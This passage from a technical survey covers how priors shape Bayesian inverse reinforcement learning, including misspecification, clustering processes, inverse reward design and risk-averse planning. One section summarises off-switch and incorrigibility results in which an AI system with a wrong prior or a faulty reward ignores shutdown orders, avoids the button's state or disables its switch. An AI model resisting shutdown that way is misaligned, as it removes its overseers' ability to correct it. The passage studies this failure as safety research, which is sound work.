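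Their prior favours machines that mostly give no reward and stay in the same memory state. With two possible reward values and three memory states, each extra rewarded transition or change of memory state divides a machine's prior probability by three. Since averaging two machines makes little sense, they search for the most probable one. In a world with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2, the noisy expert averaged 1.37 per episode, and an agent trained on the inferred reward averaged 2.0. Agents trained this way also matched or beat the expert in two other small worlds.

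Topper and colleagues gave the method the correct number of memory states and the possible reward values in advance. They also tested each inferred reward in the same world where the expert had acted, so the results provide little evidence about new environments. A machine with three memory states cannot count ten visits, however much data is used to train it. Similarly, if the state leaves out history that the reward depends on, no prior over functions of that state can represent the reward, however flexible the prior is.

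### When the truth is outside the support

Statisticians call a model misspecified when it does not contain the process that generated the data. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under conditions on the prior's mass and the model's complexity, the posterior for independent observations concentrates around the distribution in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that prior mass near this closest distribution is not enough by itself to guarantee concentration.

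The observer can also become confident about rewards that the data cannot determine. Suppose the prior is flat on [−1, 1] for each reward, but the true rewards are 5 for the park and 1 for the street. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the walker takes the park on 97% of mornings. The largest gap between the two rewards that the prior allows is 2, which predicts 86%, so the posterior moves towards that gap. A gap of 2 requires rewards of 1 for the park and −1 for the street. After 100 mornings, the observer is more than 99.9% sure that the walker dislikes the street, although the walker actually likes it. Behaviour on these two routes depends only on the gap, so this certainty about the street comes entirely from the prior's bounds.

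If the walker took the park on 97 of those 100 mornings, the true reward makes that record about 1,300 times more likely than the best available reward does. This gap cannot be seen in the posterior, which only gives the probabilities of the available rewards relative to one another. An observer would have to compare the predicted 86% with the actual 97% to notice the problem.

Some kinds of misspecification are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that regression that assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right function when the errors have another distribution. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove a similar result for a robot that learns linear reward weights by maximum likelihood from noisy human orders. An incorrect value for the human's reliability rescales the estimated weights but leaves the robot's actions unchanged.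 This does not hold for a fully Bayesian robot, because the assumed reliability changes how much weight the data get relative to the prior.

### An assistant that stops deferring

The consequences are more serious if the learner also decides whether to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that uncertainty about rewards gives a robot a reason to let a human switch it off. Let U be the value to the human of an action the robot is considering. The robot can act, which is worth E[U], switch itself off, which is worth 0, or let the human decide. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, letting the human decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. For example, if U is equally likely to be 1 or −1, acting is worth 0 and letting the human decide is worth 0.5.

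That advantage depends on the prior's support. If the robot's prior excludes negative values of U, max(U, 0) always equals U, and the robot gains nothing by asking. If the robot also thinks the human makes a mistake 1% of the time, an action worth 1 is worth only 0.99 after consultation, so the robot expects to do better by ignoring the switch.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this argument with a small game. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows. In the game, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programming error changes the sign, and the system calculates the gamble's value as 2 + 52θ. Both possible results, 2 and 54, exceed 1, so it gambles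 whatever the human orders. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This loss occurs 5% of the time, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The rest of the game contributes at most 1.45, so the expected value is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

A shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system assigns a lower value to shutting down than to continuing. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can get an expected value of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. But if the system can avoid the state in which the shutdown button works, the faulty version does so, and the expected value is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working correctly. A reward exactly equal to what it would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit.

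Carey's main example uses a sign error in the reward function, and he says a small change to the game would produce the same failure from a wrong prior. If the system has the correct reward formula but gives θ = 1 a prior probability of zero, it will treat every shutdown order as a human mistake, no matter how often the human repeats it. The result is different if the prior probability is one in a million. If the human is modeled as picking at random between two orders 1% of the time, each shutdown order multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199, and the system obeys the third order. A tiny prior probability is therefore much safer than zero, but only if the human can repeat the order before the damage is done.

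The game shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. The result also depends on the numbers, since the human's expected value would be positive if the loss were 20 instead of 50. Carey argues that the failure should be taken seriously because a shutdown button exists for cases where everything else has gone wrong, including cases where the prior is wrong.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with the correct posterior never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better when the human is not fully rational. In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with exactly the right features, and still learned the correct reward in the end. They conclude that designers should err towards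 including too many features.

They also propose a test for missing features. With the right features, their maximum-likelihood robot always follows the first order it receives, as long as some reward could make that order the best one. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks what fraction of the orders its model would have followed if each had been the first. If that fraction is well below 100%, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, the robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

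Carey responds that the test depends on the part of the model that may be broken. Suppose the system cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. If the human always orders the good one, the system predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then carries out the bad one for ever. This is the missing-feature problem again, now in the description of actions, and checking predictions cannot reveal a distinction that the model's records leave out. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately, with the rest of the system having no incentive to disable it.

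The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes it as a debate over whether conditional obedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues think, or a bug, as Carey thinks. If the robot's model is right, disobeying a mistaken human is useful. But a robot with a wrong model has the same reasons to disobey and no internal sign that it is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a point the off-switch researchers had raised themselves: a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its switch, learn, and then decide, so even a prior that includes the truth does not guarantee deference in every situation.

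### Widening the support

The obvious remedy is a prior that covers more possibilities. Carey doubts that a prior can cover all of them, because reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally intractable. More limited extensions are practical. Choi and Kim's method in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, keeps the reward linear but lets the learner build its own features.

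The researcher supplies yes-or-no "atomic" features, such as "within three cells of a red object", and the learner joins them into composite features with "and" and "not". For example, the composite "green and not noisy" can represent the preference of the walker who likes trees only in quiet places. The prior on which atomic features go into which composites is the Indian buffet process, with atomic features as customers and composite features as dishes. The first customer takes a Poisson-distributed number of dishes with mean a. Customer i then takes each existing dish with probability equal to the number of earlier customers who took it divided by i, and adds a Poisson-distributed number of new dishes with mean a/i. A customer can take many dishes, unlike a customer in the Chinese restaurant process, who sits at one table.

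The expected number of composite features (the dishes) is a(1 + ½ + … + 1/M) for M atomic features, or about 5.4 when a = 1 and M = 128. The prior therefore favours rewards with few composite features but allows any number. A further part of the prior switches many atomic features off. Any function of yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of composite features, so with normally distributed weights the prior's support contains every reward function of the supplied features. The prior also gives reasonable probability to sharp thresholds, which take a single composite feature, whereas a smooth Gaussian process makes them extremely unlikely. The thresholds can lie only at the cut-offs the researcher supplied.

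Choi and Kim tested the method on objectworld, with much the same reward rule as in the GPIRL experiments. With optimal demonstrations, it performed about as well as GPIRL and better than FIRL. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, it performed better than both. In one example, it described the reward with four composite features, while FIRL used 21. Two of the four matched the true rule. Another added a penalty near a third colour, although that colour had no effect on the true reward. A reader can spot this error in the list of features, which would be hard to do with a Gaussian process. On the simulated highway, the method did slightly worse than GPIRL.

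Choi and Kim call it a "small assumption" that the supplied atomic features include everything relevant to the reward. It is small in objectworld, where the experimenters wrote the reward themselves, but for people it is the assumption that fails in the missing-feature case. If nobody recorded the dogs in the park, the method can try every combination of greenery, noise and distance and still infer that the walker is indifferent to dogs.

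## What the prior is centred on

Researchers usually centre their priors on something bland, such as a standard normal base measure G₀ or a mean function of zero, and expect the data to outweigh it. This happens for some questions about rewards, but for others no amount of data can outweigh the prior.

### The weight on the base measure

Suppose for now that the observer could read people's reward functions directly. Let A be a set of reward functions, such as those that rank the park above the street. If m of the n people have rewards in A, the data add m to the first parameter of the Dirichlet process's beta distribution for G(A), which was αG₀(A), and n − m to the second, which was α(1 − G₀(A)). The posterior mean is the first parameter divided by the total:

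E[G(A) | data] = (αG₀(A) + m)/(α + n) = α/(α + n) × G₀(A) + n/(α + n) × m/n.

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior guess G₀(A) and the observed share m/n. With α = 1 and 1,000 people, G₀ has a weight of 0.001.

For the Pitman–Yor process, the weights come straight from the restaurant rule. If there are K distinct rewards and nₖ people have the k-th, then

Under a Pitman–Yor prior with base distribution G₀, concentration α and discount d, the expected probability of a set A of reward functions, given n draws from G with K distinct values, is E[G(A) | data] = (α + dK)/(α + n) × G₀(A) + Σ (nₖ − d)/(α + n), where nₖ is the number of draws equal to the kth distinct reward and the sum is over the distinct rewards in A.

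If 1,000 people share ten reward functions, with α = 1 and d = 0.5, the weight on G₀ is 0.006. If all 1,000 have different reward functions, it is 501/1,001, or about 0.50.

### A share that never moves

Rewards that vary continuously across a population never repeat, so K always equals n and the weight on G₀ tends to d. James (2008) proved in *Large sample asymptotics for the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process* that the whole posterior then converges to the single distribution dG₀ + (1 − d)P₀, where P₀ is the truth. This limit equals P₀ only if d = 0, which gives the Dirichlet process, or if G₀ = P₀. Jang, Lee and Lee (2010) similarly concluded in *Posterior Consistency of Species Sampling Priors* that, within the Pitman–Yor family, essentially only Dirichlet process priors are consistent.

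The posterior also concentrates on this wrong answer. Suppose 90% of the town prefers the park and no two people have the same reward gap. Let G₀ be a standard normal distribution for the gap, so that half of people prefer the park under G₀. After 1,000 people, 900 of whom prefer the park, the Pitman–Yor estimate with α = 1 and d = 0.5 is 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The true share is more than 16 standard deviations away. A Dirichlet process with the same α and G₀ gives 90%, with a standard deviation of about one point.

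Franssen and van der Vaart's limit theorem covers populations that are partly discrete, as real ones may be. If a fraction λ of the population has continuously varying rewards and the rest fall into exact types, the posterior estimate keeps a share dλ of its weight on G₀, however much data is collected. With d = 0.5 and 40% of the town outside any exact type, that share is 20%.

Letting the data choose d does not help. Under a Pitman–Yor prior, the probability that n rewards are all different is

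(α + d)(α + 2d)…(α + (n − 1)d) / [(α + 1)(α + 2)…(α + n − 1)],

which rises towards 1 as d approaches 1. A sample without ties therefore pushes the estimate of d towards 1, where the answer would be G₀ and nothing else. Linero's example with a prior on α goes wrong for much the same reason. Estimation works better when the truth is discrete. Franssen and van der Vaart (2022), in *Empirical and Full Bayes estimation of the type of a Pitman-Yor process*, show that if the share of the j-th most common type falls like 1/j^a, with a above 1, the estimate of d settles at 1/a.

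A discrete truth makes the Pitman–Yor posterior consistent, but not always trustworthy. Franssen and van der Vaart's limit theorem has the posterior centred on the observed shares plus an error of

(dK/n) × (G₀ − the distribution that gives every observed type equal weight).

If type shares fall like 1/j^1.5, a sample of 1,000 people contains about 140 types, and dK/n is 0.07 when d = 0.5. With a million people it is 0.007. The error shrinks like n^(−1/3), but the posterior's standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/2), so nominal 95% intervals eventually miss the truth almost every time. To avoid this when the observer is estimating what proportion of people want something, shares have to fall faster than 1/j². The observer knows every term in the error, so it can subtract the error, as Franssen and van der Vaart propose.

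*Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (2015) plays down the inconsistency. It argues that discrete priors are meant for discrete data, and that people with continuous data should instead place the prior on the hidden parameters of a mixture model. IRL also places the prior on something hidden, because the observer sees the trajectories but not the rewards.

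### When only behaviour is visible

Two walkers with slightly different reward gaps can easily produce the same record over ten mornings. The learner can then put them in the same cluster, which would be impossible if their rewards were observed directly. K in the weight formula becomes the number of clusters in the sampler's current arrangement, which can be far below n. If the sampler groups 1,000 walkers into 40 clusters, the weight on G₀ with α = 1 and d = 0.5 is 2%.

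Theorems about mixtures support this more hopeful view. Nguyen (2011), in *Convergence of latent mixing measures in finite and infinite mixture models*, studied Dirichlet process mixtures in which each observation is a person's hidden parameter plus noise from a known distribution. He proved that the posterior converges to the true distribution of the hidden parameters in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Scricciolo (2012), in *Adaptive Bayesian density estimation using Pitman-Yor or normalized inverse-Gaussian process kernel mixtures*, proved a similar result for Pitman–Yor priors with any d below 1. Her result allows the hidden parameter to vary continuously over a bounded range, where observing it directly would leave a share d of the posterior's weight on G₀ forever.

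So James's theorem does not carry over to mixtures. But convergence can be extremely slow. With normal noise, Scricciolo's bound on the error shrinks like 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand people to a million lowers it by only 29%. Convergence is much faster when the population has finitely many exact types. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that a Dirichlet process mixture then recovers the distribution of types with an error of nearly 1/√n. The prior still governs details finer than this error, including the number of small clusters.

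These theorems assume that the amount of noise per person stays fixed as the number of people grows. For a fixed group of people, longer records have the opposite effect. The more mornings the observer has for each walker, the less likely two walkers with different gaps are to share a cluster. K then rises towards n, and the weight on G₀ for the next person rises back towards d.

How soon this happens depends on how close together people's rewards are. A thousand mornings of data determine a gap near zero to within about 0.07. If 1,000 walkers have gaps with a standard deviation of 1, neighbours are typically about 0.003 apart, so much of the sharing remains. But two people whose rewards have 16 independent standard normal weights, the number of features in Choi and Kim's gridworld, are about 5.6 units apart, so fairly short records could separate everyone. G₀ is therefore most likely to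 keep its influence under a Pitman–Yor prior when rewards have many features and records are long, as IRL researchers usually want.

### What the behaviour has to identify

The consistency results for mixtures also require identifiability, which means that different distributions of rewards must produce different distributions of behaviour. This holds when each observation is a parameter plus normal noise, but it may not hold when the observations are walks to work.

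Short records are one obstacle. Let p be the probability that a given walker takes the park on any morning. The probability of k park mornings out of m is a constant times the population average of p^k(1 − p)^(m − k), which is a polynomial in p of degree m. Data from an unlimited number of walkers with m mornings each therefore determine only the averages of p, p², …, p^m. A town with K types has 2K − 1 unknowns (K values of p and K − 1 free shares), so ten mornings per walker can identify at most five types.

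If each walker is observed on only one morning, and half of all walkers are in the park, a tiny α and a huge α both fit the data perfectly. When α is tiny, almost everyone in the town has the same reward, and the only shared reward that fits is indifference between the two routes. When α is huge, the rewards in the town are distributed like G₀, with half the people preferring the park and half the street, some of them strongly. Observing more walkers can't distinguish these two cases unless the same walkers are observed again.

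Longer records solve that problem, but another remains. In *Partial Differential Equation Barriers to Identifiability in Infinite Mixture Models*, Le, Bariletto and colleagues (2026) give a general test for when a mixture's hidden distribution cannot be recovered. The test uses f(x | θ), the probability of data x from a person with parameters θ. If f satisfies a differential equation in θ that holds for every x, and the true distribution of θ has a density bounded away from zero on some small region, then infinitely many other distributions of θ give exactly the same distribution of data. Their leading example is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, which satisfies the heat equation. A wide bell curve can be made by mixing narrower ones with different means, so the data cannot distinguish people who are individually erratic from steadier people who differ from one another.

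The walker's behaviour satisfies an even simpler equation. Raising both rewards together changes no choices, so

∂f/∂R(park) + ∂f/∂R(street) = 0.

Raising both rewards equally for some people and lowering both equally for others produces a second town that behaves like the first, because each person's gap between the two rewards stays the same. If β also varies between people, different combinations of β and gap can produce the same behaviour, because behaviour depends only on their product. Le and colleagues prove that in such cases no estimator can reduce the error in its estimate of the hidden distribution to zero without extra assumptions about the model or the population.

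In Bayesian IRL, G₀ supplies the extra assumptions. Suppose that under G₀ the two rewards are independent standard normal variables. Their sum is then independent of their difference, and behaviour depends only on the difference. The expected distribution of the sum across the town therefore stays exactly as it is in G₀, however many people the observer watches and for however long. G₀ determines all of this expected distribution, not just a share d of it, whether the prior is a Dirichlet process or a Pitman–Yor process.

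### Reversion to the prior mean

A Gaussian process returns to its centre as the features of a place move away from the data. Suppose the learner has inferred a reward of 2 at one place, with v = 1 and a length scale of 1. With a constant prior mean μ, the prediction formula at distance r becomes

μ + (2 − μ)exp(−r²/2), with variance 1 − exp(−r²).

| Distance from the known place | Prediction, prior mean 0 | Prediction, prior mean 3 | Standard deviation |
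|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.86 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2.99 | 1.00 |

The data have almost no influence on predicted rewards three length scales away from them. With a prior mean of 0, unfamiliar places look much worse than the known one, and with a prior mean of 3 they look better. GPIRL uses a prior mean of zero, and Levine and colleagues justify predicting rewards in new environments from the posterior mean alone because it is the most likely value. Three length scales from the data, that value is close to the prior mean, which the researcher chose.

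Behaviour often doesn't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, which makes a prior mean of zero harder to justify as a guess about unfamiliar states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that watching a noisy expert under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant, which is close to the best case. In a single environment, potential shaping usually leaves more than a constant undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition on the transitions under which only a constant is undetermined for rewards that depend only on the state.

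Adding the same constant to the reward of every state would be harmless here. But a zero-mean prior keeps the rewards of unfamiliar states near zero, while the rewards of familiar states can shift together by a constant, and that constant determines how the two groups compare.

Suppose the town has one park and nine streets, all far apart in feature space, and behaviour shows that the park is worth exactly 1 more than each street. The rewards are then 1 + c for the park and c for each street, with c unknown. Under a zero-mean Gaussian process with v = 1, the most probable c minimises (1 + c)² + 9c², which gives c = −0.1. The park gets 0.9, each street gets −0.1, and a completely unfamiliar place gets 0, slightly better than a street. If there are instead nine parks and one street, the most probable c is −0.9, so each park gets 0.1 and the street gets −0.9. The unfamiliar place still gets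 0, which is now almost as good as a park.

The walker still prefers parks to streets as much as before. This prior assigns an unfamiliar place the average reward of the places on the researcher's list. If the nine streets had nearly identical features, they would count as roughly one place, and the unfamiliar place's reward would be halfway between those of the park and a street. The average may be a sensible guess for a place the walker has never had the chance to visit, but it isn't based on anything the walker did.

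One could choose the constant by another convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, describes all the rewards compatible with a policy and picks one by a least-squares criterion, weighted by how the expert behaves. This makes the statistical problem well defined but adds no evidence about how unfamiliar places compare with familiar ones.

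### Planning with the posterior mean

A learner that keeps its uncertainty could in principle notice that it knows nothing about the unfamiliar place. Whether this affects its behaviour depends on how it plans. For any policy π, the expected return averaged over the posterior is

E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s | π) × E[R(s) | D].

The posterior affects the choice of policy only through the mean reward of each state, so Ramachandran and Amir could find the best policy by optimising for the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximising expected reward therefore ignores all the uncertainty in the posterior. The equation assumes that the learner gains no further information while it acts, but a machine that can ask questions or wait for a correction can use its uncertainty, as the off-switch game showed.

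In the earlier example of a town with one park and nine streets, suppose the park closes and a riverside path opens that is unlike anything on the map. The path's predicted reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a street's has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.32. An assistant that maximises expected reward therefore sends the walker along the river, despite a 46% chance that the walker likes it less than the street. There is a 15% chance that the walker likes it less by more than one unit, which is more than the gap between park and street. Making v 100 times larger would not change the plan, because v cancels in the formula for the mean.

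The Pitman–Yor problem affects decisions in the same way when an assistant plans by the mean. Suppose the observer knows the rewards of 1,000 people, no two of them identical, and the park is worth 1 more than the street on average. With d = 0.5 and a base measure centred on zero, the expected gap for the next person is 0.5. If a canal path is known to be worth 0.7 more than the street, the assistant would send this person along it, although the average person would be better off in the park.

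### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues respond by treating the reward function an engineer writes for a robot as evidence about what the engineer wants. They interpret it in light of the environment for which the engineer wrote it, because the engineer had certain situations in mind and the function may go badly wrong in others. They call this inference problem inverse reward design.

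Rewards are weighted sums of features. Let w̃ be the weights the engineer wrote, w the weights the engineer really wants, and φ̃ the average features of the paths that a robot given w̃ would follow in the training environment. The engineer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

Here β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives

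P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w) × P(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards the engineer could have written. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of these, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations amounts to ordinary IRL. The robot works out what it would have done in training with w̃, pretends that it saw β demonstrations of this behaviour, and infers a reward from them.

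Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' test world, Lavaland, is a grid with dirt, grass, target squares and lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 5% lava. No path in training touches lava, so the lava weight affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. They write that rewards producing similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely, but the formula makes them equally likely only if the prior already did. If the prior is centred on zero, a robot that plans using the posterior mean treats lava as neutral and prefers crossing it to crossing any terrain with a negative weight.

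Their robot plans for the worst case instead. It draws a set of weights from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest reward under the least favourable of them. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot avoids it. Taking the minimum separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, because the latter needs a single sampled reward that gives low values to every kind of terrain, and a limited sample may not contain one.

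Worst-case planning again depends on where each candidate reward's zero is set, which preferences don't determine. Suppose the learner has two candidate rewards. Under one, the canal is better than the park by 1, and under the other, the park is better by 1. If both candidates give the park a reward of 0, the worst case is 0 for the park and −1 for the canal, so the learner chooses the park. If both give the canal a reward of 0, it chooses the canal, even though each candidate's preferences are unchanged. Maximising expected reward avoids this problem, because adding a constant to any candidate changes the expected reward of every option by the same amount.

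Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and tried three reference points. Setting the reward of the starting state to zero tends to make the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Setting the reward of the average training features to zero makes it fall back on behaving as it did in training. The third option compares each path with the total reward available under the same weights. The training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and the researchers expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

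In the experiments, the robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also coped with a version in which lava gave the same reading as a target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on another. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square, and it still mostly avoided lava when the engineer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. When the reward was defined on the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The other robot's inference problem was harder because it had to use a reward linear in the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of those measurements.

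Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method, which is that a robot that avoids whatever it does not understand will avoid even something valuable, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that using the posterior to choose what to ask the designer would be very important.

### Softer forms of caution

Later methods make the degree of caution adjustable. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies the idea to posteriors from Bayesian IRL. It maximises the conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst part of the posterior. The planner is cautious if that part is the bottom 5%, and maximises expected reward if it is the whole posterior. The user can also choose how to measure a policy's performance, and measuring it against a reference policy can deal with the missing zero. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement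 Learning* (2025) uses conditional value at risk in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent is unsure about the transitions as well as the rewards.

A simpler rule subtracts the variance from the expected reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compared several rules and found that subtracting the full variance worked best. An agent using this rule took consistently more predictable actions than one that ignored uncertainty. But while it was still unsure of the true reward, it kept to very safe routes that earned much less.

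Either rule would keep the walker off the riverside path. The path's advantage over the street has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.1, so subtracting the variance gives −1.0. The average over the worst 5% of the posterior is −2.06. Both results depend heavily on v, which had no effect on the plan when the assistant used only the mean. Far from the data, v is as much the researcher's choice as the prior mean, so a cautious plan depends on both choices.

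The variance rule also depends on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 12 and multiplying β by 12 leaves the walker's behaviour unchanged. The path's advantage then has a mean of 0.0083 and a variance of 0.0076, and the assistant chooses the river after all. Conditional value at risk scales in proportion to the rewards, so it gives the same decision in any units.

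## How many kinds of values the prior expects

A Dirichlet or Pitman–Yor process doesn't require a researcher to specify how many kinds of people there are, but it still implies an expected number of clusters, which depends on α, d and the sample size. Data can correct this number, but less reliably than they can correct an estimate of the share of a town that prefers the park.

### Counting clusters before any data

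In the Chinese restaurant process, the i-th person arrives when i − 1 people are already seated and starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of clusters among n people:

E[Kₙ] = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1), which grows like α log n.

With α = 1 and 1,000 people, the expected number of kinds of values is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Increasing the number of people to a million adds about seven more.

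Under a Pitman–Yor process, the chance of a new cluster also depends on how many clusters there already are, so the expected number follows a recursion:

E[Kₙ₊₁] = E[Kₙ] + (α + dE[Kₙ])/(α + n).

Each cluster makes further ones more likely, and the expected number grows like a power of n. Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010), in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*, give the approximation

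E[Kₙ] ≈ Γ(1 + α)/(dΓ(α + d)) × n^d,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 1,000 people with α = 1 and d = 0.5, the approximation gives 71 and the recursion gives 69.

| People | Dirichlet, α = 1 | Pitman–Yor, α = 1, d = 0.25 | Pitman–Yor, α = 1, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 69.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 136 | 2,255 |

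The processes also differ in how many single-member clusters they produce. With α = 1, a Dirichlet process produces exactly one on average, whatever the sample size. With d = 0.5, about 36 of the 69 clusters have a single member, so an observer who uses that prior expects about 36 of the 1,000 people in the sample to have values that nobody else in the sample shares.

### What else α decides

In a Dirichlet process, α also controls how closely the distribution of values in the town matches G₀. An observer who expects about 47 kinds of people among 1,000 needs α = 10. If half of G₀ prefers the park, that observer must also expect about half the town to prefer it, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With α = 1, the standard deviation is 35 points, but the expected number of kinds drops to 7.5. No value of α lets the observer expect many kinds of people and still be very unsure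 what share of them prefers the park.

In a Dirichlet process, α sets both the expected number of clusters and how far the population's mix of values tends to vary from the base distribution. The Pitman–Yor process has a second parameter, d, which loosens this connection. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrators, and the base distribution gives probability one half to some set of reward functions. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the expected number of clusters is 69, and the share of the population whose reward functions are in that set has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A Dirichlet process with the same expected number of clusters needs α of about 17, which reduces the standard deviation to 12 points.

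Lee (2026) points out in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* that α also determines the probability that a randomly chosen person belongs to a component covering more than half the population. This probability is 0.5^α, so it is 50% when α = 1 and 0.1% when α = 10. Researchers often put a default prior on α, such as a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to 1. This default gives an expected 4.8 clusters in a sample of 100 and a 59% probability that a randomly chosen person belongs to a majority component. Someone who chose it because they expected "about five kinds" may well have had five kinds of similar size in mind.

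Under the default, the expected number of clusters also depends on sample size, rising from about 4 among 50 people to about 8 among 2,000, while the 59% stays the same. Lee recommends asking researchers how many clusters they expect in their sample and how sure they are, solving for the matching gamma prior, and then checking what it implies about the sizes of the components. In Lee's simulations and applications, which come from education research, a different prior could considerably change the inferred number of clusters even when it hardly affected the estimates for individuals.

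### A vaguer base measure opens fewer clusters

The restaurant rule doesn't involve G₀, so G₀ has no effect on the expected number of clusters before any data arrive. It matters as soon as the observer has a newcomer's record x. The weight on an existing cluster is nₖP(x | rₖ), and the weight on a new one is αm(x), where

m(x) = ∫ P(x | r) G₀(r) dr

is the probability of the record averaged over all the rewards that G₀ might produce. Widening G₀ brings more rewards into the average that fit the record badly.

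Suppose 20 walkers form a single cluster that is indifferent between the park and the street, and a newcomer takes the park on eight mornings out of ten. As before, β is 1 and γ is 0.9. Let α be 1, and let G₀ be a mean-zero normal distribution over the park–street gap.

| Standard deviation of the gap under G₀ | m(x) | Probability that the newcomer starts a new cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00204 | 9.5% |
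| 10 | 0.00060 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.00006 | 0.3% |

A researcher who widens G₀ to assume less about people's values therefore assumes more strongly that the newcomer has one of the sets of values already found. The effect is much larger when rewards have many features. If a long record determines 16 weights precisely, increasing each weight's prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 divides m(x) by nearly 10¹⁶.

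Statisticians call the general problem Bartlett's paradox, after a commentary Bartlett published in 1957. As the prior on an unknown parameter gets wider, a Bayesian comparison increasingly favours the hypothesis that fixes the parameter, whatever the data. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that this is a paradox only for people who accept the common fallacy that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge.

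### The advantage of large clusters

Suppose 95 people belong to a cluster that values the park one unit more than the street, and 5 belong to a cluster that values it one unit less. Under the restaurant rule, the prior odds that a newcomer joins the large cluster rather than the small one are 19 to 1. The small cluster becomes more likely only if the newcomer's recorded behaviour is more than 19 times as probable under that cluster's values as under the large cluster's.

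If a newcomer takes the street on six mornings out of ten, their record favours the small cluster by 6.05 to 1. Ignoring the chance of a new cluster, the probability that they belong with the park-lovers is still 76%. With seven street mornings, the record favours the small cluster by 36.6 to 1, and that probability falls to 34%. A Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from both counts, which raises the threshold from 95/5, or 19, to 94.5/4.5, or 21.

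Wallach and colleagues call this the "rich-get-richer" property. It is reasonable if the hundred people are a random sample of the town, because the newcomer is then much more likely to be a park-lover, but it is misleading if the observer mostly recorded people who live beside the park. Errors can also compound, since each street-lover placed in the large cluster makes the next one more likely to be placed there too.

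Wallach and colleagues studied an alternative, the uniform process, in which a newcomer joins each of the K existing clusters with probability 1/(K + α), regardless of size. The expected number of clusters then grows like √(2αn), which is about 45 for 1,000 people when α = 1. This prior predicted unseen carbon nanotechnology patents better than a Dirichlet process did. Its drawback is that the probability of an arrangement depends on the order in which people arrive, so the rule no longer corresponds to independent draws from some unknown G.

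### Extra clusters that never go away

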